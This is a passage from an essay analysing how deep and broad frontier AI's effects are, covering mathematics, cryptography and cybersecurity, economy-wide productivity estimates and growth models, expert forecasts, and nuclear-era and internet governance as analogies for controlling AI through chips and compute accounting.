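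These advances in capability have already begun to change how researchers work. STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027, but its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow describes a proposal that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's recent papers and test how well the candidate understands them.

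For centuries a mathematician's reputation depended mostly on proving things first. If models find many of the proofs, being first becomes a worse sign of ability, and explaining results or choosing good questions becomes a better one. This is a deep change for a small profession, but it has had little effect outside it so far, because most people never use a new theorem.

### Cryptography and computer security

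Cryptography is an exception, because billions of people depend on its mathematics every time they pay online or log in to an account. Much of cryptography relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

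So far this is almost entirely a change in capability, since there is no sign that anyone has used the weaknesses in an attack. But as with nuclear deterrence, people can respond to a capability that nobody uses. Both companies brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. The discoveries are already having a practical effect, because replacing cryptography across large organisations is slow and expensive.

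Computer security shows the opposite pattern: AI has had large practical effects but has introduced little that is new in kind. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had noted growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

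Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month. At the October rate, a full month would bring about 1,600, at least eight times as many. Investigators suspect AI in many of these cases, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many involved it.

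Attacks that take less work can change a field deeply even if each attack is ordinary. A small firm with mediocre security used to be fairly safe because few skilled criminals had time to attack it, and automation removes that protection. Defenders have the same tools, and 85% of information security analysts in the survey by Bick and colleagues use generative AI at work. So far AI has mostly changed the number of attacks and how fast defenders have to respond, including at many organisations that have never bought an AI product.

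### The whole economy

American productivity has grown at a healthy but not extraordinary rate. Preliminary official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) show output per hour rising at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly rates vary widely, and the previous quarter's was 2.1%. Third-quarter output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

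Growth has been faster since 2019 than in the 2010s, but three of those years came before ChatGPT. It is still below the 2.8% a year that the United States averaged from 1995 to 2004, when firms were learning to use computers and the internet. No one could tell from these figures alone that machines had begun to prove famous theorems.

Workers' own estimates of the time they save suggest a similar conclusion. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues used a standard model of production to estimate that time savings of 1.4% could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, the 2.2% savings in spring 2026 would raise productivity by about 1.7% in total. Savings were about 1.6% in late 2024, so their growth since then could have added roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is more than the 0.16 points that Oliner and Sichel attributed to computers between 1970 and 1992,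 though the two methods are very different.

This estimate assumes that workers turn the time they save into extra output, though some surely take longer breaks instead. It also relies on their guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. They report saving about 20 minutes for each hour of use, roughly the same as in late 2024, although the models improved greatly in between. Perhaps many of them still use AI for emails and summaries, which older models already handled well.

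The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* found a much larger association. It compared industries' productivity growth between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, measured relative to each industry's pre-pandemic trend. Where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity had grown by an extra 2.9 percentage points over the whole period. European data also showed a positive association. The economists stress that this does not show that AI caused the growth, because the industries that adopted it fastest may have been improving for other reasons.

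Arithmetic supports their caution. If each 10 points of adoption had added 2.9 points of productivity, 43% adoption would have added about 12.5 points in less than three years. American output per hour grew 2.2% a year, or only about 6% over that time. Either productivity would have fallen sharply without AI, which is hard to believe, or most of the association has some other cause.

Executives report even smaller effects. In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI*, a survey covering four countries, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, although more than two-thirds used it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Some individual firms report larger gains. A law firm in the St. Louis Fed's regional survey estimated that AI saved each lawyer two to three hours a week, and an accounting firm estimated that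 its capacity had increased by 30% to 40%. Firms with dramatic results are more likely to describe them, so these cases are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

National output is an imperfect measure of AI's benefits. Spending on data centres raises output while they are being built, whether or not anybody later becomes more productive by using them. American private investment in AI grew from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. National output also leaves out most of the benefit of free services. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it. That is about half of 1% of gross domestic product, which is large for a new product but too small to change the overall result.

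Frontier AI thus has little aggregate depth yet, despite its depth in programming and mathematics. This is unsurprising under the weak-link formula, since AI assists with about one work hour in sixteen and hardly affects nursing, driving or building.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Whether people could undo these changes depends first on who has the models. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can make an exact copy, and the developer cannot recall, correct or switch off the copies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using cheap models of this kind.

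MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that part of the skill of designing nuclear weapons exists only in people and is lost unless they pass it on. Training a new frontier model also takes skill that people learn from each other, and if every laboratory stopped for a generation, their successors would probably have to relearn a good deal of it. But they could run the existing models without it. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas someone who copies a bomb design still has to obtain the fissile material and build the bomb.

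Hardware is the main physical limit. The largest models need expensive chips, which wear out and which few companies can make, so a government that controlled the supply could make released models harder to use on a large scale. It could do little about smaller models that run on ordinary computers.

Models whose developers keep the weights secret are far easier to withdraw. Anthropic or OpenAI could withdraw a model within hours if nobody had stolen its weights. But the best models with public weights are only some months behind, so users who lost access could often switch to a slightly weaker model that nobody can withdraw. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test, the abilities of models with public weights are already practically irreversible, but abilities that only frontier models have are not.

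### Could people work without it?

Dependence on AI at work is still modest in most occupations. A country that lost electricity would face a catastrophe within days, but if every AI model stopped working tomorrow, Americans would lose only the 2.2% of work hours that they think AI saves. People who use AI in a given week would lose just over two hours of a 40-hour week. They would be annoyed and fall a little behind, but nearly all of them did the same job without AI four years ago.

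Business owners describe a stronger dependence. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) summarises a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small businesses using AI thought that limiting access to it would slow their growth, and 75% thought that it would hurt their profits. However, the Chamber lobbies against regulation, and few owners would say that losing a useful tool would make no difference. A business that grows more slowly can also still operate. The Goldman Sachs finding that few firms have built AI into their core operations suggests that most could still go back to working without it.

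Going back to working without AI would hurt software development most. At a company where a model wrote 90% of the recent code, the engineers reviewed that code but did not write it. Without the model, they could probably maintain it, though much more slowly, but they could not write new code at anything near the current rate. The company would have to abandon projects or hire many more programmers.

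Those programmers might be hard to find in 20 years. UNU reports a concern that heavy reliance on AI tools slows the development of people's skills. If firms also hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn to program well without AI, and the human substitute for it will gradually disappear. Dependence made electrification irreversible in the same way. The process has hardly begun for AI, because most experienced workers trained before 2022, and employers could still prevent it by continuing to train people.

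### Discoveries that outlast the models

Results that AI has already produced are much harder to undo. If every copy of the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture vanished, mathematicians could still read the proof, check it with Lean and build on it. Nobody would want to undo that discovery, but a published method for breaking a widely used cipher would be just as hard to undo.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their cryptographic methods and can withhold them for now, but this probably only delays their spread. The two companies made their discoveries separately, so a third group with a good enough model could do the same. That group would also know that there is something to find, as the engineers who copied the first atomic bomb did.

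Limiting the harm from such a discovery is easier than erasing the discovery. As with CFCs, people can switch to a substitute, and cryptographers already have one in the newer standards. Once an organisation has replaced its old algorithms, knowing how to break them is of little use against its new messages. But if the weaknesses affect encryption, replacing the algorithms will not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

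## How deep frontier AI's effects may become

Frontier AI has changed programming and mathematics deeply but has barely affected national output. This could be the usual slow start of a general-purpose technology, or the beginning of a change as large as the industrial revolution.

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1870s, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out, and electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers did not change that long-run rate. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them. If AI is one more technology of this kind, it could remake many jobs and still leave growth near 2%. The industrial revolution, by contrast, raised growth from almost nothing to a rate at which incomes rose steadily in each generation. A comparable change today would push growth far above anything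 in the American record.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. But even economists who use the same method produce estimates that differ by a factor of 30.

### Two estimates from one formula

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Merali (2025) estimates about 20% in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Both use Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the average saving there.

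| Factor | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | 100% |
| Average gain on each task | 27% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| Product | 0.70% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's published total is slightly lower than this product because its inputs differ slightly. Using Merali's larger gain per task multiplies the result by about 6.5, and dropping the 23% multiplies it by about 4.3.

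The 175.1% comes from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali randomly gave each person one of 13 language models or none, then paid them for tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. People with a model earned 81.3% more base pay per minute because they finished sooner. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by a further 8%. Merali extends that trend five years, to the middle of the decade, which gives 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.751. A worker with AI would then produce 2.751 times as much per hour as one without it, a gain of 175.1%.

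But the formula requires a cost saving, and 175.1% is a gain in output. A worker who produces 2.751 times as much per hour makes each unit at about 36% of the old cost, a saving of 64%. Using that saving lowers Merali's total from 20% to 7.2%. The gap would be wider if the trend ran for the full ten years. Merali's method would then use an output gain of 317% and give a total of 36%, while the equivalent cost saving of 76% would give 8.6%.

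After this correction, the two estimates differ by a factor of about ten. Most of this gap comes from the 23% figure, so the main disagreement is about how many of the exposed tasks firms will hand over to AI.

### Which inputs look dated

Acemoglu's 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a system built for one task. A general-purpose model costs much less to apply to one more task, so 23% is probably too low. Merali's 100% is surely too high for a single decade. It rests on the assumption that cheap models are enough for adoption, but people in some occupations, such as medical secretaries, use generative AI far less than one would expect from their tasks.

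The 27% figure is also old, since it averages early results from call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks, who used far weaker models than those of late 2026. The 19.9% exposure figure dates from 2023. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, which would double any of these totals.

Merali's experiment is also dated. Participants used a plain chat window with few tools. The models raised base earnings by 83 cents a minute on analysis and writing, but by only 18 cents on tasks that involved several steps in other software, and the smaller effect could easily have been chance. Merali warns that the design may understate what models can do on these multi-step tasks. Models now work as agents that operate other software themselves, as Sumner's rewrite of Bun showed.

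Acemoglu argues for a lower estimate instead. Early studies mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn and whose results anyone can check. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no objective measure of success, and allowing for this brings Acemoglu's estimate below 0.53%. The distinction is good and fits the record of 2026, when AI advanced most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work.

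Even so, Acemoglu's maximum of 0.66% over a decade already looks too low. If American workers used all the time they thought AI was saving them by spring 2026 to produce more, productivity would rise by about 1.7%. If they used only half of it that way, the gain would still exceed 0.66%, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. The comparison is loose because it relies on workers' guesses and sets output per hour against total factor productivity.

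With Merali's figures restated as a 64% saving, the total is 1.7% if only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. It rises to 14.5% if all of them are worth automating and the exposed share is 40%. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs in 2024, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Even 14.5% over ten years is about 1.4% a year, somewhat less than information technology added to American productivity growth in the late 1990s. By this method, AI looks like another large general-purpose technology.

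The method made this result almost inevitable, because it includes only the effect of making a fixed set of tasks cheaper. It leaves out the possibility that AI takes over more tasks each year, including some in research.

### Tasks, machines and ideas

Jones and Tonetti's 2026 model includes both. Before running it, they calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work without limit and at no cost. They assume this work earns half of labour's income, or a third of all income in the economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the weak-link formula gives a gain of about 19%. Merali gets nearly the same gain, 20%, from a very different assumption, that AI nearly triples output per hour in about a ninth of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's result depends heavily on the elasticity, and would be 50% at 0.5 and nearly 240% at 0.75.

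In the full model, producing anything requires a fixed list of tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so tasks keep moving from people to machines. The gain comes after a task moves, as the machine keeps improving much faster than a person in the same job would have. The move brings no sudden gain because firms switch when the two cost the same.

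By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, which relies on ChatGPT's reading of history, people still did 28% of tasks in 2000 and 19% in 2023. The human share therefore shrank by about 1.7% a year. When the division of income between labour and capital is steady, growth in output per person is roughly

growth = p + x/(1 − σ)

where p is how fast people get better at the tasks they still do, x is the rate at which the human share shrinks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti set p at 0.5% and σ at 0.3, so the formula gives 0.5% + 1.7%/0.7, or 2.9%. A small drag from other causes, which fades over time, brings this close to the 2% that Americans are used to.

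The tasks that people do are the weak links, so growth comes mainly from automating more of them rather than from improving machines at tasks already automated. Automating more tasks also lets the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks.

The model also has a feedback loop. A richer economy spends more on research, which produces ideas that improve machines, and the machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks. But ideas also get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, researchers need eight times the resources to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

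Jones and Tonetti summarise the balance in a number called Φ (phi). It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. If Φ is above 1, each round of extra output pays for a larger one and growth explodes. If it is below 1, the rounds get smaller and growth settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year.

### What the simulations show

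Jones and Tonetti ran two versions of the model. In one, machines keep improving as they have across American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere" after the long, rapid improvement of computer chips, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The growth and income figures in this table come from Jones's May 2026 slides, which are newer than the March paper.

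| | The past continues | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Yearly growth in 2040 | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |

If past trends continue, growth will take more than half a century to reach 3%. By 2060 people would be only about 15% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. That figure was 19% in the January version of the paper and 13% in the March version, so the exact number isn't very reliable, but the acceleration was slow in all three versions.

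In this version of the March paper's model, Φ is 0.95, which implies that growth eventually rises and settles at 19% a year (0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05). No country has ever sustained a rate close to that. The result depends heavily on Φ, since a value of 0.90 would give 9%. Growth would also take so long to reach its final rate that hardly anybody now alive would see it.

In the fast version, Φ is about 2 and growth explodes. Using the March figures, income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed a person. "Infinite" here means that the forces in the model would no longer hold growth back. It isn't a literal prediction, because the model leaves out limits on land, energy and raw materials.

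A more immediate problem with the fast version is that it begins in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, but American output per hour has grown by only 2.2% a year since late 2019. The path could still be right with a later start. If it began in 2026, growth would reach 13% in about 2046.

Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. As examples of jobs that people will probably do for at least several decades, they mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If 3% of tasks stay with people permanently, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In the slow version, this path and one with full automation look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures from the next few decades to determine which one the economy was on.

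Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Will people remain the weak links?

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double the fast path. The forecasts differ mostly over when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this by around 2030 and thinks Jones's slower path puts it in the 2040s or later. Once people are no longer the weak links, their slow improvement no longer limits growth, and something else, such as energy, does.

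The growth formula shows how large a break with history this would be. For growth of 30% with σ at 0.3, the share of tasks that people do would have to shrink by about 21% a year, compared with 1.7% a year since 2000. Half of the remaining human tasks would disappear about every three years. (The formula stops applying as machines approach the last task, so this describes the way there and not the end.)

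Bayesian Investor has a fair reply to anyone who finds this hard to believe because of the historical record. Jones and Tonetti's data sources end between 2017 and 2023, so they could not show a break caused by general-purpose AI. The evidence for such a break is strong in software and mathematics. It is much weaker for physical work, where Bayesian Investor relies on recent demonstrations of robot dexterity and extrapolates from a trend measured on software tasks. Robots, unlike copies of a program, also have to be manufactured, powered and repaired.

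AI may take longer to replace workers in particular jobs than experts predict. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more. Radiologists do many things besides reading scans, so software that helps with one part of the job can make the rest more valuable. This protects workers only while some part of the job is left for them, and Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI takes over every task.

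*The AI Industrial Explosion* goes further, arguing that once machines can do all labour, neither scarce resources nor construction delays would prevent rapid growth, so a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. Jones and Tonetti's model supports this, since growth explodes in their full-automation case even on the slow path. The disagreement about growth is therefore mostly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining jobs, and economists have no special expertise in that.

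Of the weak links AI could remove, research would matter most, because new ideas can strengthen all the others. Jones and Tonetti include automated research in their model, but it advances at the same pace as the automation of other work. Frontier AI has developed less evenly. In 2026, models were proving famous theorems while hardly affecting nursing or construction. If AI automates research well before other work, ideas will arrive sooner than in the simulations, and machines will take over other tasks sooner too.

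How much sooner depends on the parts of research that AI cannot speed up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by the economist Benjamin Jones in which the research steps hardest to improve limit the effect of AI on all the rest. Mathematics has few such steps, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it, but a new medicine still has to go through years of trials. Such bottlenecks make explosive growth less likely, though *Bridging Distant Ideas* also cites a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite them if automation advances fast enough.

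Faster research could also have deep effects that barely show up in economic growth. Conversable Economist suggests that better health might matter more to people than extra income, particularly if AI helped researchers add decades of healthy life.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for a slow and manageable transition is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society at the pace of earlier technologies and remain a tool that people control. The term allows for large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They contrast this with the view that AI will become a superintelligence, an unprecedented kind of entity.

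Their argument depends mainly on the gap between inventing a method and adopting it. Narayanan's slides on the essay describe four stages. The first is invention, which produces a new method or capability, such as large language models. The second is innovation, which turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. The third is early adoption, when some people start using the product, for example to make simple apps for themselves. The fourth is adaptation, when people and organisations adjust to what the product makes possible. In this example, everybody might use software made for them personally. Each stage has its own pace, and a breakthrough in methods does not necessarily speed up the later ones.

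Events since 2025 support this premise in most of the economy. Models improved greatly between late 2024 and spring 2026, yet workers reported saving hardly any more time per hour of use. Software is the important exception. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, invention, product and adaptation followed each other within about two years. Software companies had unusual advantages: their staff understood the tools, mistakes did little harm, and they didn't need a regulator's permission. The gap therefore seems to depend more on the kind of work than on AI itself, and it can be very short.

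Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that adoption in such fields lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions and regulators slow it down. Self-driving vehicles fit this pattern. Jones points out that a car completed a desert course without a driver more than 20 years ago, in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Driverless trucks began to carry freight in Texas only in 2025.

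Computer security is an exception because criminals need no approval to use AI. AI-assisted attacks rose markedly in autumn 2026, and defenders have to respond at the attackers' pace, however cautious their institutions are. Speed limits work when the people who would use a technology also answer for its mistakes, but they do little to slow people who want to do harm.

Another premise is that tests of AI models are poor evidence of their usefulness. Passing a law exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because the exam covers what is easy to test. Merali's experiment gives this premise some support. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7, but people who used the models scored about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong. They improved the weak models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse.

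This finding could also count against Narayanan and Kapoor. If the person lowers the grade, an employer has a reason to remove the person, which might speed up adoption. The objection to tests is also weak in mathematics now, because the Unique Games Conjecture was an open problem that researchers wanted solved, and the proof is itself the useful product.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can stay in control of capable AI, and that much human work will become directing and supervising it. The work of Anthropic's engineers roughly fits this prediction, since they increasingly instruct the model and review its output. Their view also gets some support from security, where Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks. But supervision does little good if the supervisor cannot follow the work, a problem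 that STOC's new rules for authors address.

The essay has drawn strong criticism, including *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), which suggests that it is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't bear on whether the essay is right. A more serious difficulty is working out what would count as evidence against it. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone who had adopted their view for that reason might have misunderstood it. A thesis about adoption should not depend on one model, so the proofs of autumn 2026 do not refute it either. Evidence against it would have to come from the later stages, for example if hospitals or builders reorganised their work around AI within a few years, or if people tried to restrain AI systems and could not.

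Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about slow adoption has held up in most occupations so far, but their premises about safety limits and tests have each failed in at least one important field. Even if they are right about the pace of change for most people, they could be wrong about some of the most important changes.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a large group of people for their predictions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting. A separate group represents the general public. The survey uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their overall effect on society. The name comes from the scale for earthquakes. Forecasting Research Institute's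 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for spring 2026:

| Level of AI's impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: at most a "technology of the decade" | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: "technology of the century" | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
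| 10: "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

These are average probabilities, and the first row is 100% minus the other three. Level 8 roughly matches the view that AI is another great general-purpose technology. Experts gave it a 35% probability, the highest of any single level, and gave the two higher levels combined the same probability. They therefore thought AI was about as likely to rank with agriculture or above by 2040 as to rank with electricity.

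Their expectations had risen since the institute first asked the question in summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Still, 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

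The experts' other answers sit a little awkwardly with these. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as an affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If so, the chance of its happening by 2039 was 25%, which makes about 20% overall. Yet the experts gave 35% to levels 9 and 10 by 2040. Some of them apparently expect AI to rival agriculture before it can match most professionals. It is also possible that they answered the two questions separately and never compared them. (One figure is an average and the other combines medians, so a small gap would mean nothing.)

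The forecasts also came before the proofs and cryptographic discoveries of autumn 2026, and some were becoming outdated while the survey was still open. The panel's median forecasts were that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. By December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although "often" is a lower standard than 80%. The panel is likely to revise its forecasts upward the next time the institute asks, although being too cautious about software does not prove that it was too cautious about society.

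Silver's scale suits a survey because it ranks very different technologies in a single order, but a single ranking cannot show what kind of change a forecaster expects. Two panellists could choose level 8 for different reasons. One might expect a deep but fairly narrow change, in which AI transforms science, programming and computer security while most people go on working much as before. The other might expect a shallow but very broad change, in which AI makes every job in the economy somewhat easier.

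The scale also has no separate category for effects that are possible but have not happened. Nuclear weapons might rank well below electricity for what they have done since 1945, but far above it after a large nuclear war. A forecaster who thinks AI will probably be useful but has a small chance of causing a catastrophe can express this only by putting some probability on the highest levels. Another forecaster's hope that AI will cure most diseases would look the same on the scale.

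## What the classification implies for policy

Breadth largely determines how much disruption controls cause, because a limit on a narrow technology affects few people, while a limit on a broad one affects much of the economy. Depth raises the stakes, which gives governments a stronger reason to want controls but also a stronger reason to escape them.

### Why scarce uranium was not enough

In 1946 nuclear weapons looked about as easy to control as a powerful technology could be. Only the United States had them, hardly any industry used nuclear energy, and every bomb needed uranium or plutonium made from it. A committee under Dean Acheson, an American under-secretary of state, and the public official David Lilienthal tried to take advantage of this. According to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, their report said that inspection alone could never make a ban on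 atomic weapons safe. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) says the committee wanted an international authority to own all the world's uranium and thorium mines and oversee nuclear plants. Inspectors would then not have to guess a government's intentions, because any mine under national control would itself break the rules.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority would still have owned and controlled every dangerous step from mining to enrichment. But Baruch added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb,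 proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards, so the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what it was doing.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two countries' interests conflicted around the world. Better terms might not have saved the plan. Its narrow subject made such a radical proposal possible, since nobody yet knew whether nuclear energy had much economic value and few businesses stood to lose. But nuclear weapons had changed warfare so deeply that both governments had a reason to refuse.

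Uranium also turned out to be much more common than experts had thought, so by the 1950s the plan to own all the mines was no longer practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had the more modest job of checking what countries did with nuclear material. Summerscales adds that Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, helped countries such as India and Pakistan towards nuclear weapons.

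The record of these checks, known as safeguards, is mixed. Iraq hid an enrichment programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but it still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Alliances deserve some of the credit, because countries under American protection had less need for a bomb. Counting a scarce material gives other governments warning, but they still have to agree on a response.

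### Nuclear weapons and the internet

In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) compares nuclear weapons with the internet and argues that any new technology redistributes wealth and creates winners and losers. Its effects on world politics, he argues, depend on the technology itself and on how far the public sector drives its development. Governments paid for nuclear weapons and owned them, so an agreement needed only a few signatures. The internet also began with public money, but by the mid-1990s private companies ran most of it and anyone could join cheaply. An authority that owned every dangerous part of the internet would also have owned much of ordinary commerce.

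Governments mostly regulated early computing through the sectors that used it. The US Congress passed a law on credit records in 1970, one on electronic payments in 1978 and one that covered electronic health records in 1996. This approach suits a shallow technology because officials who know the industry can deal with its failures. A faulty payroll program, for example, causes roughly the same problems as a payroll clerk's mistakes. Where computers mattered to military power, governments tried something closer to nuclear controls. The United States and its allies limited exports of fast computers to the Soviet bloc, but they had to keep raising the limit as ordinary machines exceeded it.

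Drezner also argues that world politics affects the pace of technological change, as well as being affected by it. This makes it harder to infer from a technology's profile how governments can control it, because earlier governance can shape that profile. Nuclear explosives, for example, stayed narrow partly because governments restricted tests and kept the material to themselves.

### Chips as a counterpart to uranium

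The advanced chips that developers use to train frontier AI are a partial counterpart to fissile material. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that governments could verify an agreement on frontier AI by accounting for computing power. Tracking the best chips is feasible because few companies can make them, and each chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second. If a country can show what nearly all its chips were doing, it has little computing power left for a secret project.

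Rough arithmetic supports this for training. Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but is busy only 40% of the time. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so training takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. That many chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

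The comparison between chips and uranium gets much weaker once a model has been trained. Every new bomb uses up more fissile material, but copying a trained model uses up no chips, and running a copy takes far fewer than training did. Engineers also keep getting the same ability from less computation, so a fixed limit on computing power restricts less each year. Laboratories can also use chips remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes an American rule that now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

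An even bigger difference is that the chips and models that could be misused also have ordinary uses. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal, a privately owned uranium mine would have been suspicious in itself, whereas a privately owned data centre is a normal business. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. That might help limit what armies do with AI, but it would do little to stop a criminal from misusing a coding model, because the criminal's copy is the same as everyone else's.

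### Rules for uses and rules for models

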